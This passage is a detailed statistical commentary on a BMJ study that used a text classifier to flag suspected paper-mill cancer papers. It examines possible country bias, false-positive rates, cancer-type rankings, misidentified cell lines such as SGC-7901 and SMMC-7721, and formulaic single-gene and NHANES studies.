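Responses on The BMJ's website in April and May 2026 raised the possibility that the model penalises non-native English. The model is not given authors' names or addresses, but a title and abstract can still reveal a paper's origin. Some abstracts mention Chinese patients or a hospital in Guangzhou. Others use phrases or sentence structures that are common among Mandarin speakers, or that a popular editing service prefers.

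Learning such clues would have helped the model classify its training papers. If nine in ten of the 2,202 mill papers had Chinese first authors, a cautious assumption given the 96.8% in the earlier retraction study, the training data included nearly 2,000 Chinese mill papers and 101 Chinese controls. Any sign of Chinese origin would then indicate a mill paper about 95% of the time. The 600 Taiwanese controls weaken this link, but if the model couldn't tell Taiwanese English from mainland English, a sign of Mandarin-influenced writing would still indicate a mill paper about 74% of the time.

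The controls did not include ordinary Chinese papers, so the model could not learn how honest work from China differs from paper-mill products. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge a "residual risk" that the model associates Chinese scientific writing with paper mills.

A general penalty for non-native English is less likely. Outside China, the United States and the five other countries in the table, the model flagged about 60,000 papers, or roughly 4% of all papers from those remaining countries. English is not the main language in most of the large research countries in this group, such as Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea and France. The share would be much higher if the model reacted strongly to any second-language English. Liang and colleagues found that detectors of AI-generated text misjudge non-native writers. That finding may therefore apply here only in a narrower form, to the conventions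 of particular countries.

Part of the gap could also arise because China publishes a different mix of papers. Chinese papers in the corpus are probably more recent than American ones and may include more laboratory studies of single genes, which the model flags more often. But neither the mix of years nor the mix of cancer types can explain a share of 36% by itself, because the yearly share for all countries peaked at 15% and no cancer type exceeds 22%. Both figures include the Chinese papers, so the shares for other countries must be lower still. A narrower comparison, for example of microRNA studies in stomach cancer from the same year, could shrink the gap further, but Scancar and colleagues give no country shares within topics.

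### The Chinese papers that the model missed

Over the two tests, the model failed to flag 433 mill papers, and 90% of these had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. If the model had merely learned to recognise Chinese English, it should have missed few Chinese mill papers. Scancar and colleagues conclude that the result "does not indicate systematic over-flagging".

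China's 90% share of the missed mill papers should be compared with its share of the 3,370 mill papers in the tests, not with its 47% share of all 6,745 papers. Half of these 6,745 were controls, which cannot be missed mill papers. Nearly all the controls came from outside China, so including them lowers China's share.

The article doesn't give China's share of the mill papers, but it can be calculated from the other figures if none of the control papers had a first author in China. First authors in China wrote 47% of the 6,745 papers, or about 3,170. Those would make up 94% of the 3,370 mill papers, or between 93% and 95% allowing for rounding in the published 47%.

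The model missed about 390 of 3,170 Chinese mill papers (12%) and about 43 of the 200 from other countries (22%). China's share of the misses, 90%, is therefore slightly lower than its share of the mill papers. On these figures, the model was better at catching Chinese mill papers, as one would expect because they dominated its training set.

The assumption about the controls is not quite true. If the internal test had the same mix of controls as the training pool, it included about 13 Chinese ones. Some of the external controls came from the four elite journals, and some of those papers may have had first authors working in China. With 137 Chinese controls, about 4% of the total, China's share of the mill papers would fall to 90%, and the model would have missed Chinese and other mill papers equally often. With more Chinese controls, it would have missed Chinese mill papers more often than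 others, but the difference would be far smaller than the published gap of 43 percentage points suggests.

The model missed 390 Chinese mill papers and left 64% of the Chinese papers in the corpus unflagged, so it does not simply flag everything from China. The misses can't rule out a moderate bias, though, because the complaint is about honest papers that the model flags, and a miss is a mill paper that it fails to flag.

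Scancar and colleagues write that they would be concerned if any country were over-represented among the false positives. The tests could hardly have detected such over-representation among Chinese papers. The internal test had about 13 Chinese controls, so even a false-positive rate of 30% would have produced only four wrongly flagged papers. These controls would also all have come from elite journals, where the false-positive rate is probably lowest.

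### What depends on the false-positive rate for Chinese papers

Any estimate of the share of Chinese cancer papers that come from mills depends on how often the model flags genuine Chinese papers. The table shows estimates from the correction formula for imperfect tests, using the Chinese flagged share of 35.7%, a sensitivity of 87% and assumed false-positive rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate for Chinese papers | True share of mill papers | Number of mill papers | Flagged Chinese papers that come from mills |
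|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 38% | 190,000 | 93% |
| 10% | 33% | 166,000 | 81% |
| 20% | 24% | 117,000 | 57% |
| 30% | 10% | 50,000 | 25% |

At a false-positive rate of 4%, close to the internal test's, almost all the flags are right. At 30%, three quarters are wrong, and the model has flagged about 134,000 genuine Chinese papers. The number of mill papers differs by 140,000 between the first and last rows, which is about 5% of the corpus.

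The internal test is weak evidence of the false-positive rate. About ten of its 12 false positives probably came from the 88 or so Taiwanese and Chinese controls, a rate of 11% (95% interval roughly 6% to 20%). That interval would put the true share for China between about 24% and 37%. But most of these controls were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Ordinary papers from mainland China could have a higher rate, which the interval doesn't allow for.

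China's lead over other countries is much more certain than the size of that lead. Outside China, the model flagged 3.9% of papers. If it catches 87% of paper-mill papers, at most about 4.5% of papers outside China came from mills. For the true share in China to be that low, the model would have to flag more than 33% of genuine Chinese papers, seven or eight times its internal false-positive rate, and nearly all its Chinese flags would be false.

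The gap could also be smaller than it looks because the model may miss many mill papers from outside China, having been trained on few of them. If it detected only 30% of these papers, up to 13% of papers from outside China could come from mills. Combined with a false-positive rate of about 28% for Chinese papers, this would eliminate the gap. Both errors would have to be large and exaggerate the gap, which seems unlikely but has not been tested.

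The figures for the other five countries are more sensitive to false positives. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the true share for Iran would be about 13%, and at 20% it would be close to zero. A rate of 13% would account for every flagged paper from Pakistan and Malaysia. Scancar and colleagues did not select controls specifically from any of the five countries, so their tests provide almost no information about the model's errors on papers from them.

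### A sample that would settle it

The most direct check would be to draw about 400 flagged Chinese papers at random and investigate each one. That would be enough to estimate the share that come from mills to within about five percentage points, and the possibilities in the table range from 25% to 93%. Even 100 papers would be enough to tell a mostly correct set of flags from a mostly false one. The investigators should not rely on the wording that led to the flag. They should also examine unflagged papers from the same years and topics, without knowing which papers were flagged, because people who expect fraud tend to find it. They could count unresolved cases first as genuine and then as mill products to get a range for the share.

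A second sample could measure the false-positive rate. It would need several hundred Chinese papers known to be genuine, from provincial hospitals and middling journals as well as leading universities. With 400 papers, the margin of error would be about three percentage points if the rate were 10%, and four if it were 20%. It would be hard to verify the papers without choosing only the best work. For example, a research team that can show its laboratory records may also write better abstracts than most.

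Scancar and colleagues could run two easier checks on data they already have. The first is to calculate the flagged share of Chinese papers from 1999 to 2003. The earliest retracted mill paper that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found appeared in 2004, so nearly all of those flags are probably false. The flagged share for all countries in those years was around 1%, but this doesn't show that the false-positive rate for Chinese papers was low, because they were then a small part of the corpus. If they made up 3% of it, even a false-positive rate of 30% among them would add only 0.9 percentage points to the total. A low rate in these early Chinese papers would be only partly reassuring, because topics and writing habits have changed since then.

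The second check would separate the effect of language from that of content. An editor could rewrite a few hundred flagged abstracts from China in the style of a native English speaker, without changing the experiments or results, and the researchers could then run the model again. If most of the scores fell below the threshold, the original flags would be due largely to the English. If the scores hardly changed, the likelier cause of the flags would be the topics and structure of the studies, although honest and fabricated studies can share those too.

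## Cancer types: stomach, bone, liver and lung

Stomach cancer has the highest flagged share, followed by bone and liver cancer. China's high flagged share affects this ranking because China publishes far more of the research on some cancers than on others.

| Cancer type | Flagged papers | All papers on this type | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 18,398 | 82,690 | 22% |
| Bone | 8,458 | 39,433 | 21% |
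| Liver | 26,730 | 136,719 | 20% |
| Lung | 28,435 | over 145,000 | under 20% |

Scancar and colleagues report that for most cancer types, between 10% and 15% of papers were flagged, and that breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers have the lowest shares. Most types are above the 9.87% for the whole corpus, probably because the large literatures on breast and blood cancer pull the average down, and because many papers in the corpus deal with no single type of cancer.

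Lung cancer accounts for the most flagged papers, about 11% of the total. QUT's press release also lists it with stomach, liver and bone cancer among the types with "especially high rates", but the text of the article doesn't give the share of lung cancer papers that were flagged. The limits in the table follow from lung's rank below liver, which puts its share under 19.6% and the number of lung cancer papers in the corpus at 145,000 or more. If the share is in the usual range of 10% to 15%, the corpus has between 190,000 and 284,000 lung cancer papers, and lung has the highest count mainly because so many people study it.

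The flagged shares for stomach and bone cancer differ by less than one percentage point. Their order means little, because a few hundred bone cancer papers mislabelled by the AI could reverse it.

### China's part in the research

About 405,000 of the world's 952,000 new cases of stomach cancer occur in China, according to Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Gastric Cancer*. Liver cancer is also common there. Chinese researchers have good reason to study both, and Scancar and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why high shares of papers on these cancers were flagged. This would be a composition effect, a difference between cancer types that arises because their papers come from different mixes of countries.

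A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. The model flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of papers from elsewhere. If both rates were the same for every cancer type, the flagged share of a type would depend only on *c*, the proportion of its papers that are Chinese:

flagged share = 0.357 × *c* + 0.039 × (1 − *c*)

To produce the 22% for stomach cancer, *c* would have to be about 58%. It would have to be 55% for bone cancer and 49% for liver cancer.

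Studies that count publications by country have found lower proportions than these. Klingelhöfer and colleagues searched article titles in the Web of Science and found that China had contributed to 8,931 of 23,604 stomach cancer articles with a known country up to 2017, or 38%. However, China's share of the output of the ten most productive countries was rising steeply and reached 51% from 2013 to 2017. For hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form of liver cancer, *A systematic review of progress on hepatocellular carcinoma research* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) put China's share at 35% of papers from 1991 to 2020, based on the corresponding author's country.

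The available counts for bone cancer cover only osteosarcoma, a tumour that mostly affects children and adolescents. China contributed 869 of 2,258 papers (38%) in *A 10-year bibliometric analysis of osteosarcoma and cure from 2010 to 2019*. It contributed 417 of 821 (51%) in *Research trends and hotspots in the immune microenvironment related to osteosarcoma*, which includes papers up to 2023.

| Cancer type | Chinese proportion needed | Chinese proportion found | Flagged share expected from country mix | Actual flagged share |
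|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 58% | 38% to 51% | 16% to 20% | 22% |
| Bone | 55% | 38% to 51% | 16% to 20% | 21% |
| Liver | 49% | 35% | 15% | 20% |

Country mix therefore explains about half or more of the gap between each of these cancers' flagged rates and the corpus average. It may explain nearly all of the gap, because most of the counts stop years before the corpus does and China's output has kept growing. However, the stomach cancer study credits a paper to every country among its authors, while Scancar and colleagues use only the first author's country, so China's share looks higher in that study than it would in the screen.

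The Chinese share of stomach cancer papers would have to have risen very steeply since 2017 to explain the whole gap. If half of the stomach cancer papers in the corpus appeared after 2017, and 40% of the earlier ones were Chinese, about 75% of the later ones would have to be Chinese. It seems more likely that the model flags Chinese stomach cancer papers somewhat more often than other Chinese papers. If 38% to 51% of stomach cancer papers are Chinese, the model would have to flag 40% to 52% of those Chinese papers, compared with 36% of all Chinese papers.

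The composition effect is harder to interpret for bone cancer. Scancar and colleagues point to the number of patients in China only for stomach and liver cancer, and osteosarcoma is rare everywhere. Yet China published more than twice as many papers on osteosarcoma treatment as the United States between 2014 and 2023, according to *A 10-year bibliometric analysis in the field of osteosarcoma treatment*. The study suggests that this is due to China's large population and a research evaluation system that focuses on the number of papers and their impact factors. That kind of evaluation is also one of the main reasons researchers buy papers. A large Chinese share of osteosarcoma research could therefore be partly a result of paper mills, in which case country mix would not be an innocent explanation.

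China's share also varies widely within osteosarcoma research. It was 75% in *Trends and future directions of autophagy in osteosarcoma*, which covers autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own components. Autophagy is a narrow laboratory topic, and the model flags laboratory studies more often than other research. A cancer type with many laboratory studies would therefore have a high flagged share even if every country contributed equally. Liver cancer may be an example, since Lee and colleagues classified half of the publications on hepatocellular carcinoma as basic research.

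### Misidentified cell lines

Scancar and colleagues also point to a problem with the cell lines used to study stomach and liver cancer. A cell line is a population of cells, descended from one person's tissue, that can keep dividing in the laboratory indefinitely. The first human line, HeLa, was grown in 1951 from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, an American patient. HeLa cells grow so fast that a few stray ones can take over another culture. The culture keeps its old name, so researchers can end up testing a liver cancer drug on cervical cancer cells without knowing it.

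A cell line is called misidentified when its cells do not come from the supposed donor. Laboratories can check for this with an inexpensive DNA test that compares short repeated sequences with those in a reference database. In 1968 the geneticist Stanley Gartler showed that 19 supposedly independent human lines were all HeLa. By June 2021 an international register listed 531 misidentified lines with no known genuine stock.

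*Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports what the *International Journal of Cancer* found when it required authors to prove the identity of their cells. Between July 2018 and June 2021, the journal considered 747 manuscripts with data on 4,138 human cell lines, of which at least 216 (5.2%) were misidentified. The error rates were highest among stomach cancer lines, 25.4% of which were misidentified, and liver cancer lines, at 16%. Scancar and colleagues cite these results as 25% and 15% "of all such lines", which wrongly implies that a quarter of all misidentified lines were stomach lines.

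Six lines with a supposed origin in the stomach or liver account for 76 of the 216 cases:

| Cell line | Supposed origin | Actual cells | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-823 | Stomach cancer | HeLa | 15 |
| SGC-7901 | Stomach cancer | HeLa | 14 |
| MGC-803 | Stomach cancer | Hybrid of HeLa and an unknown cell | 12 |
| SMMC-7721 | Liver cancer | HeLa | 15 |
| BEL-7402 | Liver cancer | HeLa | 5 |
| L-02 | Normal fetal liver | HeLa | 15 |

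Chinese researchers established all six cell lines, and as far as Souren and colleagues know, only Chinese groups use them in manuscripts. Scancar and colleagues mention BGC-823 and BEL-7402 as examples, and suggest that the concentration of problematic lines in stomach and liver research may reflect weaknesses that paper mills exploit when they choose popular topics.

The faulty cell lines can't cause many flags directly, because the model analyses only titles and abstracts, which in the experience of Souren and colleagues rarely name a cell line. The connection would have to be indirect. For example, a mill writer who copies cell line names from older papers will copy the faulty ones too, and invented experiments may be easy to publish in a field whose reviewers don't object to BGC-823.

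Some evidence suggests that flagged papers overlap with papers that have cell-line problems. The model flagged 130 of 193 papers (67%) that Oste and colleagues had identified as problematic because of their cell lines. That is nearly twice the flagged share of Chinese papers in general, so it would be high even if all 193 papers were Chinese. But the 193 papers came from research into suspected paper-mill activity, so they don't represent all papers with faulty cell lines.

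Honest researchers in China could easily have used the same lines. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines*, tested lines from 28 Chinese institutes and found that 46% were contaminated or misidentified, as were 73% of those that Chinese researchers had established. Souren and colleagues add that several Chinese cell banks and companies were selling HeLa-contaminated lines, sometimes with misleading certificates. In 2019 the error rate was still around 45% among samples from Chinese hospitals. A hospital doctor who bought a liver cancer line and ran every experiment properly therefore had a considerable chance of publishing results about HeLa.

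Faulty cell lines are also a problem outside China. *The ghosts of HeLa*, a 2017 study by Horbach and Halffman, found 32,755 articles based on lines known to be misidentified. More than 36% of them came from the United States, mainly because American researchers publish so much work on cell lines. The BMJ screen flagged only 2% of American cancer papers.

In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026) described a retracted study of hepatocellular carcinoma whose main cell line was SMMC-7721, one of the lines in the table. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer biologist and one of the BMJ screen's four authors, recognised the name. She said the line "is claimed to be a hepatocellular carcinoma cell line" but consists of cervical cancer cells. The paper also had other errors. A faulty cell line is a good reason to distrust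 a paper's conclusions about the liver, but it isn't evidence that a mill wrote the paper.

Other retractions combine faulty cell lines with repeated images, which raise much more suspicion of fabrication than the cell lines do. Oncotarget (2025) investigated duplicated images in a stomach cancer paper, and the corresponding author supplied files for a correction. The editors then learned that two of the cell lines, SGC-7901 and MGC-803, were contaminated, and they retracted the paper. Another Oncotarget notice concerns a paper that used SMMC-7721 and L-02. Several of its images also appear in other papers, including pictures of lung tissue from an unrelated article.

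Researchers can also knowingly misuse cell lines without help from a mill. Souren and colleagues tracked 63 manuscripts that a journal had rejected for serious cell-line problems, after telling the authors the reason. Other journals published 50 of them, 45 with the faulty data still in them. In five cases, the authors had only renamed the cell line.

Bone cancer is a problem for this explanation. Its flagged share is slightly higher than that of liver cancer, but none of the eight misidentified lines that the *International Journal of Cancer* saw most often was a bone cancer line. The six stomach and liver lines occur almost only in Chinese papers, so their link with flagged papers may again largely reflect country mix.

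### Templates and the people who buy papers

As another explanation, Scancar and colleagues suggest that mills may have written some of their first templates for stomach and liver cancer and then kept reusing them with new genes.

Research on osteosarcoma and non-coding RNAs, such as microRNAs, shows how quickly a formulaic topic can grow. *Knowledge atlas and emerging trends on ncRNAs of osteosarcoma* counted two papers in 2000 and 417 in 2021, and the ten most influential institutions were all Chinese. It counted about 3,200 papers in total, which would make up 38% of all flagged papers on bone cancer if the model flagged every one. Many of these papers are doubtless honest, since microRNAs became a fashionable topic throughout cancer research. But microRNAs also suit papers written from a template, because there are hundreds of variants to choose from.

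Inertia, the reuse of existing templates, explains why mill papers resemble each other, but not why so many would be about stomach cancer and so few about breast cancer. A writer can change the type of cancer in a template almost as easily as the gene. The typical gene in Park and colleagues' sample appeared in papers on eight cancers. If mills switch cancers this freely, flagged papers based on reused templates should be spread fairly evenly across cancer types.

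Demand might explain this better. Hospital doctors who buy papers presumably want them in their own specialty. A surgeon who operates on stomachs and livers needs a paper on one of those organs. For an orthopaedic surgeon, osteosarcoma is the obvious choice, even though few patients have it. This would account for the high rank of bone cancer, which the other theories do not explain well. The affiliations on the flagged papers could help to test this conjecture. If it is right, orthopaedic departments should be more common among the flagged osteosarcoma papers than among unflagged ones from the same country and years.

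The inertia explanation could also be tested, using yearly figures for each cancer type. If early templates produced the ranking, stomach and liver cancer should have had the highest flagged shares from the start of the rise in flagged papers, with other cancers catching up later as mills expanded. Scancar and colleagues published the flagged share of each cancer type only for 1999 to 2024 as a whole.

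### The cancers in the training papers

The ranking could also reflect the model's training papers. In both the Retraction Watch set and the image experts' lists, the most common cancers were lung, liver, colorectal, stomach and brain cancer. A model trained on many mill papers about stomach cancer and few genuine ones might be more likely to flag a paper just because it contains the words "gastric cancer".

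The ranking of cancer types by flagged share only partly matches their frequency in the training papers. Stomach and liver cancer are near the top on both measures. Bone cancer ranks second by flagged share but is not among the five most frequent cancers in the training papers. Colorectal and brain cancer are among those five but are not in the top three by flagged share. Lung cancer, a leading topic in the training papers, ranks below liver cancer by flagged share.

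But this comparison can't rule out an echo of the training papers, because a cancer can be rare among them and still be over-represented relative to the corpus. Bone cancer makes up only 1.5% of the corpus. If it made up 3% of the 2,202 mill papers, that would be twice its share of the corpus but only 66 papers, probably too few to rank among the five most frequent types.

A third of the control papers came from the Nordic countries, where breast cancer, prostate cancer and melanoma are common and researchers study them intensively. The model may also have learned to associate these cancers with genuine work, which would help to explain why breast, prostate and skin cancer have such low flagged shares. Osteosarcoma was probably rare among the controls, so a few dozen mill papers with "osteosarcoma" in the title could have been enough for the model to treat the word as a sign of a mill paper.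 The bias may be weaker for liver cancer, because the 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan probably included many on the liver.

The mill papers that the model missed are not clear evidence against an echo. Stomach cancer accounted for 8% of them but only 4% of all papers in the two tests, and liver, colorectal and lung cancer were also about four percentage points more common among the misses. This comparison has the same flaw as the one for Chinese papers, because it includes the controls. If all the stomach cancer papers in the tests came from mills, they would make up 8% of the mill papers, the same as their share of the misses. Some controls were probably about stomach cancer, so the model may have missed mill papers on stomach cancer slightly more often than average, but the published percentages aren't enough to calculate the difference.

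Scancar and colleagues could test directly whether the choice of training papers affects the ranking of cancer types by changing the name of the cancer in a few thousand abstracts and running the model again. They would replace "osteosarcoma" with "breast cancer" in one set and do the reverse in another, and also change any cell lines or anatomical terms that identify the original cancer. If the scores hardly changed, the name of the cancer would have little effect on the ranking. If many osteosarcoma papers fell below the threshold, part of the 21% for bone cancer would come from the choice of training papers.

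A table of flagged shares by both country and cancer type would be even easier to produce, because Scancar and colleagues have already assigned the labels. If country mix explained the whole ranking, the model would have flagged about 36% of Chinese papers on each of breast, stomach and bone cancer. If it flagged a much higher share of Chinese osteosarcoma papers than of Chinese breast cancer papers, that would mean something about the research itself, the buyers or the training set also affects the ranking.

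## Research areas: laboratory biology compared with population and care research

The model flagged more than 10% of papers in cancer biology and fundamental research, in the development or evaluation of treatments, and in diagnosis and prognosis. It flagged less than 2% in epidemiology and population studies, in survivorship, supportive care and end-of-life care, and in research on health systems and policy.

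Scancar and colleagues counted a paper in every area that fitted it. For example, a study might silence a gene in liver cancer cells, find that patients in whom the gene is very active die sooner, and propose the gene as a drug target. That study could count in all three areas with high shares, so the results for those areas overlap. Much of the treatment research is probably laboratory work on drugs and cell cultures, and the corpus leaves out clinical trials, so the figure for this area doesn't mean that the model flagged a tenth of the studies in which doctors treat patients.

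The mix of countries can't easily explain the low shares. If only 6% of epidemiology papers were Chinese and the model flagged 36% of them, its rate for Chinese papers overall, those papers alone would push the area's flagged share above 2%. China's real proportion is probably higher, since it produced 19% of the whole corpus. If so, the model must flag Chinese epidemiology papers much less often than Chinese laboratory papers. This is some evidence that it doesn't simply flag features of Chinese English, although the vocabulary of epidemiology might outweigh their effect.

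### A template for a single-gene study

Most known mill papers on cancer are about genes. Byrne and colleagues found 204 cancer papers that journals had retracted because of a paper mill or other undeclared outside help, and 167 of them (82%) named a human gene in the title. A typical study has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a gene that seems unusually active in a tumour.
2. They reduce the gene's activity in cells from one cancer cell line, usually with a short RNA sequence that matches the gene. This is called knocking the gene down. Other cells receive a control sequence that should match no human gene.
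3. They check that the treated cells now make less of the gene's RNA and protein.
4. They compare how fast the two groups of cells grow and how many colonies they form.
5. They report that the treated cells grow more slowly, and suggest the gene as a target for treatment.

The abstract below is invented. A writer could turn it into a new one by replacing the words in capitals.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
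| Title | Knockdown of GENE inhibits the growth of CANCER cells |
| Background | GENE is active in several tumours, but its role in CANCER remains unclear. |
| Methods | We silenced GENE in CELL LINE cells and measured growth and colony formation. |
| Results | Silencing GENE slowed growth and reduced the number of colonies. |
| Conclusion | GENE may be a therapeutic target in CANCER. |

Longer versions link several molecules. *Knockdown of SNHG16 suppresses the proliferation and induces the apoptosis* (Piao and Zhang, 2024) connects a long non-coding RNA to a microRNA and then to a gene in leukaemia cells. With 100 candidates for each of the three molecules and 20 types of cancer, a writer could produce 20 million titles. The journal retracted this paper because some of its data closely resembled data in an earlier article by other authors about a different disease. The retraction notice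 does not mention a paper mill. Park and colleagues add that non-coding RNAs mostly have numbers for names, which readers find hard to remember, so a long series of similar papers may go unnoticed.

Byrne and Labbé (2016) gave the first detailed description of such a series in *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments*. Byrne had helped to discover the gene *TPD52L2* in 1998. Only 19 papers had mentioned it in their titles or abstracts since then, and nobody had published a knockdown study of it before 2014. Five then appeared in less than a year, on breast, stomach, liver, mouth and brain cancer, from teams with apparently no authors in common. The studies presented the same core experiments in the same order, with very similar figures.

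Two of the five papers used a control sequence that targets *TPD52L2*. The gene should therefore have been less active in both the control and experimental cells, yet both papers reported clear differences between the two groups. Journals had retracted two of the five papers by the time Byrne and Labbé published their analysis. According to one retraction notice, the authors had outsourced the experiments to a biotechnology company.

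Byrne and Labbé also compared the wording of full papers, using a scale on which 0 means the same words at the same frequencies and 1 means no words in common. Pairs of papers from one general medical journal had an average distance of 0.65, and only 1% were closer than 0.55. The average among the five *TPD52L2* papers and ten similar ones was 0.44. Their shared topic explains some of this closeness, but not the matching figures or the impossible controls.

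The search found 48 similar papers, all from China, and 30 of them appeared to use the *TPD52L2* sequence as a control. That proportion is inflated because Byrne and Labbé found many of the papers by searching for the sequence. One journal later investigated a pancreatic cancer paper with the same control. Its notice, *Expression of Concern to* (Zhao, Chen and Tan, 2018), also mentions similarities in text and formatting to other articles.

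Byrne and Labbé called this pattern "theme and variations", with the gene as the theme and the types of cancer as the variations. They estimated that the core experiments would take six months to a year of real laboratory work, which could cost more than buyers would pay for a paper. Park and colleagues later found that papers with faulty sequences tended to study well-known genes, whereas Byrne and Labbé had suspected that mills preferred obscure ones. The main gene in these papers appeared in a median of 167 publications, compared with 31 for a randomly chosen gene. Editors and readers may be more receptive to papers on well-known genes.

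Some laboratory biology is harder to fake. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that inventing whole-genome data takes about as much effort as collecting it. Studies of end-of-life care are also harder to mass-produce by swapping nouns, because they usually depend on a particular hospital, health system and group of patients.

### The test on papers with faulty reagents

Scancar and colleagues also ran the model on 873 cancer papers from three studies of suspected paper-mill activity, excluding papers they had already used to train or test it. One of the studies, *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* (Pathmendra and colleagues, 2024), examined the journals *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*.

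| Source of the papers | Problem | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oste and colleagues | Cell lines | 130 of 193 | 67% |
| Park and colleagues | Gene sequences | 425 of 567 | 75% |
| Pathmendra and colleagues | Gene sequences | 75 of 113 | 66% |
| All three | | 630 of 873 | 72% |

The result is partly independent evidence that the flags pick out problematic research. The model had only titles and abstracts, so it could not check the sequences, while Park and colleagues found the errors by comparing the sequences with a database of known genes. Chinese authorship alone can't account for the result, because 72% is twice the flagged share of Chinese papers in general.

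Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation for the flags. The three lists consist largely of studies of genes and cancer cells, which also dominate the training set. A fair comparison would use similar papers with correct reagents. Park and colleagues screened 3,778 papers from the journal *Oncology Reports* and confirmed errors in 436. If the model flagged most of those 436 but far fewer of the journal's other gene studies, flags would be clearly associated with errors. If it flagged both groups equally often, the test would mainly show that it recognises gene studies. Scancar and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

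Park and colleagues may also have selected papers in a way that slightly favoured the model. For part of their sample, they searched PubMed for articles similar to known suspect papers, and PubMed bases similarity partly on titles and abstracts. However, more than three quarters of the papers in which they found errors came from screening two journals without search terms.

Honest laboratories make reagent errors too, because nobody can recognise a gene from a string of 20 letters. Park and colleagues write that some of the problematic papers they identified "almost certainly" report genuine research. Checks on cell lines are also often missing. Souren and colleagues report that about 65% of the manuscripts using human cell lines submitted to one journal lacked valid proof of the cells' identity.

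Most of the faulty sequences in Park and colleagues' study were primers, pairs of short DNA sequences that researchers use to measure a gene's activity. Many of the faulty pairs should have produced no measurement, but the papers reported plausible results. These results are much harder to explain than a single mistyped letter. If the model flagged papers with impossible results more often than papers with simple mistakes, this would strengthen the evidence linking flags to fabrication.

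### What the model may miss in epidemiology

The low shares in epidemiology and care research could mean that mills rarely write such papers, or that the model fails to detect them. Its training examples came mainly from cancer biology, treatment and diagnosis, which also have high flagged shares. The Nordic controls probably included many epidemiological studies, which national health registers make easier to do there. The model may therefore have learned to associate words such as "cohort" and "registry" with genuine papers. It is less likely to have learned to associate all molecular biology with paper mills, because the controls from *Cell* and the other prestigious journals were probably mostly laboratory studies.

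Epidemiology was slightly more common among the mill papers that the model missed than among all papers in the two tests, including controls. The difference would probably be larger in a comparison with mill papers alone, because epidemiology was probably more common among the controls than among the mill papers.

The true share of mill papers could be much larger than a flagged share below 2%. If 5% of epidemiology papers came from mills and the model caught only a fifth of them, it would correctly flag 1% of all papers in the area, and the total could stay below 2% even with some false positives. No sensitivity has been published for epidemiology alone, so the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to several times the flagged share.

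Some population research is mass-produced. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers that used NHANES, the large US health survey, to link a single predictor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. About four such papers appeared per year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

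To write one of these papers, a researcher downloads the survey data, picks a predictor and a disease, and tests whether they are associated. The 341 papers covered 169 predictors and 138 conditions, which would allow more than 23,000 pairings. Testing many pairings produces some associations by chance. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant.

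These papers use real data, so investigators can't expose them by finding copied images or wrong gene sequences. A respected public database can also give a paper instant credibility, according to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone.

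The growth extends beyond one survey. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of papers using 36 health and biomedical datasets with forecasts based on earlier years. Nine datasets showed both a surge in papers and increasingly formulaic titles. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast. The excess may include papers that did not come from mills, because individual researchers can also use AI to produce formulaic work quickly, and new data can attract genuine studies. According to Spick and colleagues, this type of paper rarely contains traditional warning signs such as "tortured phrases", the odd rewordings used to disguise copied text.

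The evidence for a similar surge in cancer epidemiology is weaker. Papers using SEER, the main US cancer registry database, increased only 1.1-fold between 2022 and 2025, and papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour data, fell by about a fifth. Mass production could still have begun before 2022, in which case it would already be part of the baseline. Some papers based on general surveys also concern cancer. Even if the model missed all of them, epidemiology's share for the whole period would change little, because the corpus ends in 2024 and most of the surge that Spick and colleagues measured came after 2022.

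### The missing trials and reviews

A response on The BMJ's website in April 2026 objected that leaving out clinical trials raises the overall flagged share. This is true if the model would flag trials less often than other papers. Adding 100,000 trials with no flags, for example, would lower the share from 9.87% to 9.5%.

Excluding all these types of publication probably had a modest effect too. It cut the number of papers from all fields by 14%. If it removed the same proportion of cancer papers and the model would have flagged none of them, including them would lower the flagged share to about 8.5%. The share could be lower still if reviews and trials are more common in cancer research than in other fields.

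The objection matters more for treatment research, where trials would make up a larger share of the papers. The flagged share for this area, more than 10%, therefore can't be used as an estimate for the evidence doctors rely on when choosing treatments.

Scancar and colleagues had good reason to exclude trials and reviews, which probably need models of their own. The existing model would probably have flagged only a small share of trials, but nobody could have told whether this meant few mill papers or poor detection. The same reasoning applies to epidemiology and care research, which they included. A mill's template for a patient survey would have little in common with its template for a gene knockdown study, so these areas may also need their own models.

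## Change in the flagged share from 1999 to 2024

The model flagged around 1% of cancer papers from the early 2000s and more than 15% of those from the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and fell slightly in 2023 and 2024.

Sources differ on the height of the peak. Scancar and colleagues report 26,457 flagged papers out of 171,656, or 15.4%, but date this only to "the early 2020s". QUT's press release gives a peak of over 16% in 2022, which would mean at least 1,000 more flagged papers in a year of the same size. Both figures can be right if the 15.4% is for 2020 or 2021. If it is for 2022, the release is wrong or based on a different version of the data. The calculations below use 15.4%.

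### The exponential fit

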